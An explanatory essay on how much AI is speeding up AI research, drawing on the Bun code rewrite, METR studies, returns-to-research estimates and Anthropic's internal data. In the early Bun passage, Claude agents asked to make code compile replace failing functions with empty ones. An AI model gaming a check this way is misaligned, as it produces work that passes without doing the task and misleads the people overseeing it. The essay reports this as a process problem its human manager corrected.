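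Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, then tested the method on three of the 1,448 files. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, at least two others looked for mistakes, and another fixed them. The reviewers saw only the new code, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong.

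The agents had coordination problems of their own. In the first full run, they began interfering with one another's unfinished changes within about two minutes, and Sumner stopped this by prohibiting the commands responsible. Later, when he asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty ones. This stopped within a few hours after he changed the reviewers' instructions. He spent most of the project watching for such problems and correcting the process, so the cheap labour still needed a skilled manager.

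After 11 days, the new version passed all of Bun's existing tests on six platforms. The AI work before the merge would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that without AI, three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, during which they couldn't have fixed bugs or added features. He writes that the team would never have done it that way.

If each engineer cost $400,000 a year, the human version would have cost $1.2 million, about seven times as much as the AI version. It would also have taken 33 times as long, which probably mattered more than the money to a company that can't stop fixing bugs for a year. This supports the reply that hiring can't match the speed of AI workers.

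Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he isn't a neutral source. The project was also unusually suitable for AI, because the old program specified exactly what the new one should do and more than a million automatic checks could show whether it did. Few research problems have a comparable specification or set of checks. But other rewrites also seem to be taking less time. Anthropic reports in *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* that individual developers moved ten code packages to new languages in a month, each with tens to hundreds of thousands of lines, and that such projects used to take years.

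Anthropic gives each new model the same test of low-level optimisation. The model has to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks, and it can rewrite and time the code repeatedly. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

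Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is and doesn't represent a real-world training speed-up. Companies have already optimised their important training code, so they have much less to gain from optimising it further. The test is better evidence that AI can now do this sort of work than of how much real training would speed up. That ability may be enough to make optimisation worthwhile for less important code that nobody has bothered to optimise.

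The value of a speed-up also depends on how the company uses it. Suppose a program takes ten hours to run. Making it 3 times faster saves 6 hours and 40 minutes, and going from 3 times to 52 times faster saves only about another 3 hours. A company that wants to run the program once gets most of the benefit from the first improvement, but one that wants to run as many small experiments as possible can run about 17 times as many after the second as after the first.

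### What eight times as much code is worth

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much finished code per day to the shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, tried to estimate how much more research each person would be producing.

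He starts from a production function with code and all other work as its two inputs:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, not the β in Jones's equation. If β is 0.5 and other work stays the same, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.83, times as much research. Kwa calls this ratio researcher uplift.

The result hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute (an elasticity of 0.5), researchers have less use for extra code, so they would produce eight times as much only if coding had become about 23 times faster. They would then spend 17% of their time on coding, leaving more time for other work, and the uplift would be 2.75. If the elasticity is 2, they would produce eight times as much code once coding had become 4.8 times faster. They would then spend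 83% of their time on coding, and the uplift would be 2.91.

Kwa also considers the possibility that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, which lowers the estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66. His best guess for the uplift from coding agents alone is about 2.5, though he says others at METR disagree.

The formula assumes that when researchers write eight times as much code in the same time, the last line is worth about 35% as much as the last line they used to write by hand. In the earlier example, this would correspond to α = 2, which means even more small tasks worth doing than in the last row of the table. If α were 0.5, eight times as many tasks would be worth only about 10% more in total.

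Kwa defends the assumption by arguing that people wouldn't spend time on code that wasn't worth it. If extra code quickly became useless, researchers who could write it faster would move on to other work. Data on how Anthropic's researchers divide their time would help test this, but the company hasn't published any.

Kwa gives several reasons why people might not behave so sensibly. For example, writing code with AI is fun, and company policy may encourage it. AI can also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, open-source developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase is about 4.4-fold, and the uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08.

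He also describes code at METR that people would never have written by hand, such as a program that diagrams a project's tasks and their dependencies. Another person redid a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Kwa argues that if AI makes such code less than 25 times faster to write, and people still choose to write it, it should be worth at least 4% as much as ordinary code that takes the same time by hand.

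A post published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is more pessimistic. Its guess is that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because much of that code would have very little value. A reader objected that developers at good companies are responsible for what they merge, so this could be true there only if code quality had fallen a lot. But well-written code can pass a quality check and still have little value, as with a program that draws a diagram nobody needs.

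Tasks that people would not have done without AI also complicate estimates of time saved. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 records of seven technical staff working with Claude Code. An AI judge estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. If someone spends an hour with an agent on a job that would otherwise take ten, that counts as a tenfold saving. But if the result is worth only two hours of their time, their gain is twofold.

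Surveys can avoid this problem by asking people about value instead of time. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew that developers had overestimated how much AI helped them in earlier cases.

AI progress speeds up by less than the researcher uplift, because research also needs compute. Kwa uses a formula by Greenblatt in which the pace of progress is proportional to labour to the power of 0.55. An uplift of 2.83 would then make progress 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5.

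### Checking the extra work

Companies also have to check and use the extra code, and other evidence suggests that this holds them back. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized business software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineering productivity within a year. The company measured productivity by the number of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) that each engineer merged.

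He and colleagues had data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of this increase might have happened without AI, so they compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same.

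Their main estimate is that AI made developers 1.46 times as productive by this measure. With two stricter methods, the average gain after adoption was only 14 to 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. These methods probably miss some of the benefit, because the gain grew the longer people used AI. But the company gave its staff unlimited use of AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

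The extra work wasn't obviously trivial. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. But He and colleagues say that their checks don't show the value of the added code. The gain was 44% in code projects started since 2022 but 12% in older ones, where it might have been due to chance. If old and complicated AI training systems resemble those older projects, cheap labour may help less with the systems that AI companies care most about.

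Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold over the same period, so AI spending per pull request increased more than tenfold. The company's management had told everyone to use AI and hadn't limited the cost, so the spending is weak evidence of what the tasks were worth. The rise in spending as AI labour became available therefore doesn't show that α is above 1.

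Review became the main difficulty. The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company responded mostly by using AI reviewers. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The rate at which developers reversed changes didn't rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but gradual damage to the code could take longer to appear.

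Anthropic has the same problem and calls human code review a new bottleneck. It also uses an automated reviewer, which it estimates would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Code that passes automated tests still needs review. According to a summary in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark.

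The same difficulty could limit how much companies gain from trying more research ideas. Anthropic says its staff already produce far more new ideas, tools and simulations than it can pursue. If each attempt is cheap, a company could make hundreds and keep the few good ones, which would be another kind of work that nobody pays for today. Someone would still have to find the good ones, and if that takes an expert a day per attempt, a hundred attempts would take months of expert labour, which is still expensive.

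## Whether each improvement has cost more research than the last

The rarer good ideas are, the more attempts a company needs for each success. If good ideas are getting rarer, research effort comes late by step, meaning each equal improvement takes more work than the one before. AI research has a short history, so this section looks first at fields with decades of records.

### Chips, crops and medicine

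In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared how fast various fields improved with how many people were working on them. They defined research productivity as a field's growth rate divided by its number of researchers, so it falls when a field needs more and more researchers to keep growing at the same rate.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017, working-paper version) estimated the number of researchers in the whole US economy from spending. They divided investment in research, software and similar work by the average pay of men with at least four years of college, which gives the number of people the money could have paid for.

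The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The paper finds a similar decline in research productivity in the other fields it covers.

| Field | Change in research productivity |
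|---|---|
| Computer chips | −6.8% a year |
| Crop yields | About −5% a year |
| Deaths from cancer and heart disease | About −5% a year |
| Individual companies, on average | About −10% a year |
| Whole US economy since the 1930s | −5.1% a year |

Research has become harder across the whole economy, not only within individual fields. The last row shows research effort rising 23-fold while its productivity fell 41-fold, and these figures include all the new fields, such as electricity and then semiconductors, that might have kept progress easy overall.

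Equitable Growth's commentary *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, a chip is about 33 million times as dense as the first one, so the next doubling adds 33 million times as much density as the first doubling did, and it is unsurprising that this takes more people. Bloom and colleagues partly accept the point, saying that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. For automated research, though, equal percentage steps are the natural unit, because doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers a company can run, whatever the starting efficiency.

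Their results also don't mean that chip research got too hard for a growing workforce. Density grew by about 35% a year and the number of researchers by about 6.8%, so r, the returns to research effort, was roughly 35/6.8, or 5. Each doubling of density needed only about 15% more researchers than the one before, which compounds to an 18-fold increase over four decades. If the workforce had doubled each time density did, it would have had far more researchers than it needed.

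### Estimating r for software

Erdil and colleagues describe the same calculation for software. The simplest estimate of r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input.

In a rough example in their report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson start with an analysis of many kinds of algorithm, which found that the median kind improved by 28% a year on large datasets. They estimate research input from American programming jobs, which increased 12-fold between 1970 and 2014, and computer science degrees, which increased 20- to 25-fold. These all come to about 7% a year, so r is 28/7 = 4. Programming jobs alone would give 4.8, and bachelor's degrees alone 3.7.

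They warn that this estimate should be treated with especially great caution. Few programmers work on improving basic algorithms, and nearly half the kinds of algorithm in the analysis hardly improved, which would put r close to zero for those kinds.

Researchers at Epoch AI used more careful statistics to estimate r for five narrower areas. The last column of the table shows 2^(1/r), the factor by which the number of researchers must grow with each doubling of efficiency to keep progress steady.

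| Area | Central estimate of r | Researchers needed, relative to the previous doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 | 2.4 times |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 1.9 times |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 1.6 times |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.6 | 1.5 times |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | 3.5 | 1.2 times |

All the numbers in the last column are above 1, so in all five areas each improvement took more research than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues likewise take the evidence from software and other industries to show that a constant number of human researchers would make slower and slower progress. With automated researchers on fixed compute, progress could still speed up in any area where the number is below 2.

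The value of r is very uncertain even for image recognition, where the 90% range is 0.8 to 2.4. Each doubling needs 2.4 times as many researchers as the one before if r is 0.8, but only a third more if r is 2.4.

Eth and Davidson raise these figures for large language models. Including gains beyond better training, such as software that runs a finished model faster, might double r. Counting new abilities as well as efficiency might double it again. Their best guess is that r is currently between 1 and 4.

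### Problems with the estimates

Both halves of the ratio are hard to measure, starting with research input. For chess programs, Erdil and colleagues point out that we could count only the people working on the best programs, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. When a field is new, the narrow count usually grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, and faster growth in input means a lower r. Headcounts also don't account for changes in ability. If a field gets popular and its new researchers are less skilled than the old ones, research input has grown less than the headcount.

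A more basic problem is that the data often don't show that research input matters. We would expect efficiency to rise faster when more people were working on it. Erdil and colleagues tested this by comparing the full growth equation with a version in which λ is zero, so that the number of researchers has no effect. In many cases, they say, the full equation doesn't fit significantly better with any measure of input. Progress surely does depend on researchers, but when input and efficiency both rise steadily for a decade, the data contain little information about how one affects the other.

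Compute is a third problem, because it grew along with the workforce. Suppose efficiency rises 2.83-fold a year while the number of researchers doubles. If only researchers matter, r is log 2.83 / log 2 = 1.5. But if researchers and experiment compute count equally, as in the formula with σ = 1, and experiment compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as training compute for notable AI models has, then research input grows √(2 × 4.1) ≈ 2.9-fold a year and r falls to about 1.

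This is why Eth and Davidson lower their estimate to between 0.5 and 2 if compute stops growing. They also suggest that new hardware may have kept research easy. Each time chips allowed much larger models, researchers could look for methods that worked at a size nobody had explored before. On fixed hardware, they would soon have run out of easy ones to find.

### How fast algorithms have improved

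Growth in efficiency, the other half of the ratio, is just as uncertain. A statistical study by Anson Ho and colleagues found that language-model training became 2.83 times as efficient each year between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed the history from experiments and got 2.1 times a year. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, by one of the same researchers, puts the figure at 1.6 for small models of a fixed size trained on fixed data, or about 2.2 if better use of data is included.

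Estimates based on the price of using a model are much higher. Forethought cites an informal analysis in which the cost of a given level of performance halved every 3.6 months, or fell about tenfold a year. Some of that fall came from cheaper chips and lower profit margins, so Eth and Davidson settled on efficiency doubling every six months, or rising fourfold a year.

The table shows the values of r that these rates would imply under two invented growth rates for research input. A broad count of researchers might grow tenfold in a decade, while a narrow count might grow a thousandfold.

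| Efficiency gain per year | r if input grows 10-fold per decade | r if input grows 1,000-fold per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 2.1 times | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| 2.83 times | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 times | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 10 | 3.3 |

This table contains almost every value of r that people argue about. Most of the values are above 1, but they don't account for compute, and doing so could lower all of them.

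### Gains that depend on scale

To find which inventions produced the measured progress, Gundlach and colleagues removed one improvement at a time from a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements they tested saved less than half the compute. Together, all the changes since the LSTM, the design that transformers replaced, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

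This was far too little to explain the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

They extrapolated this trend to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, which was far less than that of the largest models. Including estimates for the other improvements, the total gain was about 3,360-fold.

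| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times |

The first two changes account for 88% of the gain, measured in doublings. Both are worth more in larger models.

This affects r because measured progress can rise even when researchers discover nothing. Suppose a company trains transformers for five years without changing the design, but makes each one larger than the last. Its models will seem to get more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but will show no progress when compared with the previous year's transformer. Dividing the apparent progress by the number of researchers would credit them with gains that came from buying chips.

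Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with mixture-of-experts transformers, in which only part of the model processes each word. Their measured efficiency grows by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but by 0% compared with ordinary transformers, because they are always about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. The first comparison could give an r well above 1, while the second gives an r of zero.

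If these results are right, r on fixed compute is probably lower than the historical estimates. It is also harder to interpret, because r assumes a steady stream of improvements, and two changes in eleven years are too few to count as one. The next large gain might come next month or in ten years, and we could infer little about its timing from the average rate in the past. The results also count against Hanson's view that progress comes from thousands of small insights, at least for the basic training of language models.

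But the experiments behind it were small. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters (adjustable settings), so the extrapolation to 2023 covers a very wide range. Gundlach and colleagues found few published studies of how LSTMs scale, and they acknowledge that better tuning might have shrunk the gap. They didn't test improvements in data, and the period they cover ends in 2023, before the rise of reasoning models. Ho's total is also 6.5 times as large as theirs, and many small improvements could explain part of the difference.

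### The NanoGPT speed record

Almost all of this evidence relies on guesses about who did how much work. The NanoGPT speedrun is much better documented. It is a public contest to train a small language model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed level of error as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Each record builds on the previous one's code, and anyone can read what changed.

In April, METR (2026) studied the first 77 records, which 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. These records cut the training time from 45 to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. With help from Claude Code, METR sorted the records by how original the idea was and where it came from. "Shallow" records come from steps such as upgrading a software library or changing a setting, and "breakthroughs" come from new research that others widely adopt.

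Shallow and moderate ideas made training 21 times faster, while deep ideas and breakthroughs made it only about 1.5 times faster. Ideas that contributors imported unchanged made training 6.7 times faster, ideas they adapted 3 times, and ideas they invented 1.6 times. The first 20 records came mostly from imported and adapted ideas, and only one came from an invention, a training method called Muon that large AI companies later used. A third of the later records came from inventions.

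A July follow-up by METR (2026) estimated the labour behind each record. METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records and had an AI judge estimate the hours for every record. The judge's estimates were too low for the six records, so METR scaled its estimates up by 58%.

Training time has fallen by more than half since early 2025. Throughout that period, the average record has cut it by about the same percentage, and a 1% improvement has taken about 16 hours of work. In the growth equation, this corresponds to a β of about zero, meaning that improvements didn't get harder to find. METR found this surprising and doubts that it would hold over a wider range.

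For the earlier records, set before 2025, a 1% improvement cost only about $200, compared with about $2,400 for 16 hours of work at $150 an hour. Of about $250,000 worth of labour in total, the first $50,000 produced a 14-fold speed-up and the remaining $200,000 only a 2.3-fold one. But METR's count leaves out the years other people spent developing ideas that the early contributors borrowed, so these figures are weaker evidence than they seem that later steps take more work. Imported ideas took about 2 hours per 1% improvement, and inventions took about eight times as long. Much of the rise in cost may reflect contributors running out of ideas to borrow.

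The labour estimates are also weak. For one record, the contributor remembered spending 40 hours, while the judge guessed about 7. One of the two people METR interviewed had spent roughly another 500 hours thinking and talking about ideas, compared with METR's total of 1,650 hours for everyone. If contributors now spend more of this background time on each record than they used to, the cost has been rising without showing up in the data. Both interviewees said that their tools and intuition had improved while good ideas had become scarcer, and that the two effects roughly cancelled out.

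Four of the first 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, but many recent human records would get the same rating. One agent found that the software had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. We don't know how much people guided these agents, or how many attempts failed.

For the July study, METR also ran agents, starting from record 78 and spending up to $10,000 on each run. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1%, gains that would have cost $2,500 to $3,750 in human labour. The contest's maintainer described most of the agents' changes as "fiddling with knobs" and would have rejected some as too fragile. Newer models seem to do better. The AI company Prime Intellect reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between the starting point and the human record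 in a related contest that counts training steps. But people had already shown that the record was possible, and METR found that models in some of its own tests had memorised improvements made after the record they started from.

Like frontier researchers, the contest's contributors change the model's design, the training method and the low-level code, and Muon was useful far outside the contest. But the rules fix the data, and the contest leaves out everything after initial training. Some of the tricks work only at one size, and the contest's founder doesn't expect all of them to carry over to larger models. Experiments are also very cheap. The two contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on compute, and one said that the bottleneck was ideas. The bottleneck may be different at a company whose experiments occupy thousands of chips. The contest therefore gives some evidence about how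 quickly ideas that are cheap to test run out, but little about the large-scale changes that Gundlach and colleagues consider most important.

### Beyond human level

Most of the evidence suggests that improvements have been getting harder to find, though in several areas the difficulty has risen slowly enough for a self-improving workforce to keep up. This evidence is a much weaker guide to the future than to the past.

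Estimates of how much work further improvements will take depend heavily on the curve chosen, as the NanoGPT records show in more detail than anything public about frontier research. Halving the training time takes about 69 successive improvements of 1%. If each one keeps taking 16 hours of work, five more halvings will take about 5,500 hours, or less than three person-years. Fitting the growth equation to the whole contest, including the early records that took little work, gives a β of about 1.9 when λ is set to 1. On that curve, the same five halvings take nearly 1.2 million hours, or about 600 person-years. Five halvings would also bring the training time below three seconds, which may be impossible on eight chips however much work is done.

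AI research in general must have a limit of this kind. Eth and Davidson accept that r has to reach zero once software is as good as the hardware allows. They doubt this will happen just above human level, because humans are only the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science, and there is no reason to think we are close to the smartest possible. They also expect the first fully automated researchers to need far more training compute than a human brain uses while growing up, which would leave a lot of room for better algorithms. Even so, those algorithms might take a lot of work to find.

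Improvement can also suddenly become easier. The chess program Stockfish improved fairly steadily for years, then jumped in 2020 when its developers added neural networks. An estimate of r based on the years before the jump would not have predicted it. If Byrnes is right that a different kind of AI will replace language models, estimates based on language models may be a poor guide to how hard the new kind is to improve.

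The measurements also concern a different task from the one that matters after AI reaches human level. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much compute researchers need to reproduce an existing capability, such as GPT-2's performance. Developers can keep reducing that compute without getting any closer to a system that outperforms the best human researchers, or they might build such a system with a method that does nothing for small models. To measure how quickly the work gets harder beyond human level, we would need to know how much effort went into each of several improvements made beyond that level.

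## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research enough

Nobody can yet measure how hard research will be beyond human level, but AI systems already help with research, so we can check whether that help is growing fast enough for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour or compute. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that this would require each small improvement in AI models to raise research productivity by about 15%. They estimated that recent improvements had raised it by about 9%.

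### Where the 15% and the 9% come from

Cunningham and colleagues measure models with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. One point is a small improvement, such as the one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8.

The feedback they describe has three links. A better model increases the amount of research a company gets done, more research raises algorithmic efficiency, and higher efficiency makes the next model better. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the three links multiply to more than 1:

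p × r × s > 1

Here p is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point, r is the returns to research effort, and s is the number of ECI points gained when efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.72). Research effort now includes experiment compute and the cost of running AI researchers, as well as human staff.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which makes r equal to 1. They base the assumption about effort on growth in staff at the leading companies, which has been two- to threefold a year, and in the world's stock of AI chips, which has been about 3.3-fold. They estimate s at 6.5 by comparing models' ECI scores with their training compute. The condition is then p > 1/6.5, or 0.154.

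One doubling of efficiency, which adds about 4.5 ECI points, gives the same result. When r is 1, the next doubling needs twice as much research effort to take the same time as the last, so those 4.5 points have to double research effort. That is about 15% per point with continuous compounding.

The 9% comes from comparing two models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 alongside Claude Code, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey reported in the documentation for another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point.

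At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by 48%, but it would have to raise effort by 100% for the loop to sustain itself. The three links multiply to 0.56, so the loop would have to be about 1.8 times as strong, or 1.7 times using the rounded figures of 15% and 9%.

### How firm the two numbers are

The estimate of p is the weakest part. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for it, and they think the fourfold uplift is very likely too high. Kwa's best guess of a 2.5-fold uplift would give 6% per point.

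Another method, which doesn't rely on surveys, uses older estimates of how developers can trade training compute against running costs. These imply that a model one ECI point better is as useful as having roughly 15 to 30% more copies of the old model. No company publishes what share of its research budget it spends on running AI researchers, but if the share is a tenth, one point adds only 1.5 to 3% to the company's total research effort. For one point to add 15%, the share would have to be at least half.

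The share is probably rising fast, though. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the fraction of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The fraction can't exceed 100%, so it must have started below 1%. This growth is one reason Cunningham and colleagues think p is increasing. Their 9% is also an average over more than a year, so the latest ECI points may have added more than the early ones.

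The value of r matters just as much, and choosing a different published estimate of efficiency growth is enough to change the answer. The assumption that efficiency triples each year comes from a study of initial training by Anson Ho and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a later estimate by Ho that covers every stage and puts the gain at tenfold a year. With research effort still tripling, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, which the 9% already exceeds. If efficiency at frontier scale grows only 2.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to 18%.

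The value of s looks more certain, because ECI scores have risen steadily with training compute over a very wide range. But using it here assumes that doubling efficiency improves a model as much as doubling its training compute. If the best algorithms only work at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips might discover methods they couldn't use. Cunningham and colleagues raise the more hopeful possibility that developers found methods that suit large models because they expected to build larger ones, and might have found others if they had expected their compute to stay the same.

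### A loop five to ten times too weak

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, also concluded in September 2026 that the loop is too weak, but his estimate of the shortfall is much larger. He thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to become superhuman in fields where a computer can check the answers, such as formal mathematics, but doubts that this will lead to superhuman judgement everywhere else.

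Modest changes to the first link can produce the difference between a factor of 1.7 and a factor of 5 to 10. Cunningham and colleagues treat a fourfold gain in staff productivity as a fourfold gain in research effort. They warn that the true gain is smaller, because research also takes compute. They cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. With a weight of one third for labour and σ = 1, four times as much labour produces only 1.6 times as much research.

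The table shows how many times stronger the loop would have to be under each assumption. The two lower uplift values are the ends of the range in METR's survey of technical workers.

| Staff uplift over 16 ECI points | If all research effort grows by this much | If only labour does, with a weight of one third |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 2 times | 3.6 | 11 |
| 1.4 times | 7.3 | 22 |

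The right-hand column reaches Naam's range with the same survey result that Cunningham and colleagues used. A sceptic can also use the middle column and discount engineers' reports of their own productivity. Values of r below 1 would widen the gap further, and Naam expects diminishing returns to persist even when AI systems work largely autonomously.

Naam distrusts impressive benchmark results mainly because of OpenAI's internal data on real research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. On METR's coding tasks, Claude Mythos Preview had the same 80% success rate on tasks of three hours. Naam estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would reach that rate on coding tasks of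 about four hours, 16 times as long as the research tasks. He acknowledges that the two sets of tasks aren't directly comparable.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, also self-reported, shows a similar lack of full autonomy. Anthropic, which used its own models to make the ratings, says Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, with people still supervising. Naam notes that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work in Anthropic's chart but did none of it fully autonomously.

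These figures are good evidence that AI systems can't yet do research alone, but weaker evidence about how much they speed up human researchers. Someone who has to correct an agent every 15 minutes may still finish a project in half the time, and the loop depends on how much research gets done, regardless of who supervises it.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence about the actual pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company. They conducted about 15 interviews and examined confidential data on unreleased models, training compute, staffing and algorithmic efficiency. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

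METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The estimate depends on data the public can't see. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it includes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's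 earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Compute grew no faster than before, so software has to account for the whole increase in pace. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency used to triple, which are typical figures, the two together gave about 3.8 doublings a year, 1.6 of them from efficiency. With the same growth in compute, raising the total to 1.9 times its old rate takes about 5 doublings of efficiency a year, three times as many as before. METR had thought such an acceleration would be surprising, because improvements get harder to find and progress has depended on adding compute.

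METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, and calls the attribution very uncertain. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast.

New methods can speed up AI progress even when research isn't automated. Epoch AI found that scores for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, have risen two to three times as fast as those for other models. Reasoning models explain an earlier acceleration better than the later one at Anthropic, but their effect shows that timing alone isn't enough evidence that AI labour caused an acceleration.

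The interviews provide some direct support for METR's attribution. Anthropic's staff said AI helped a lot, mostly as an assistant to people. In informal polls, those using the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If we take the polls literally, the increase would meet the 15% threshold as long as the newer model was less than 4.5 ECI points better than Mythos 5. But METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a small staff survey, citing earlier research that people judge such gains poorly, and the new polls have the same problem.

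METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This counts against the stronger versions of the argument that experiments limit research, at least at the current level of automation. But METR isn't confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information. Experiment compute might also become scarce only once much more labour is using the same chips.

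METR also says it could be underestimating the acceleration if some growth rates have risen again very recently, or if benchmark scores understate the growth in models' real-world impact. It could be overestimating the acceleration if Anthropic progressed unusually slowly in its early years, or if the gains are concentrated in tasks that are easy to check. Many research decisions, such as which large training run to attempt, are hard to check.

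Outsiders can't do much to resolve these doubts because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR acknowledges that the public must therefore rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and its own staff disagreed about what the evidence meant. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check and said that many of METR's conclusions match his own.

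### Anthropic's own criterion

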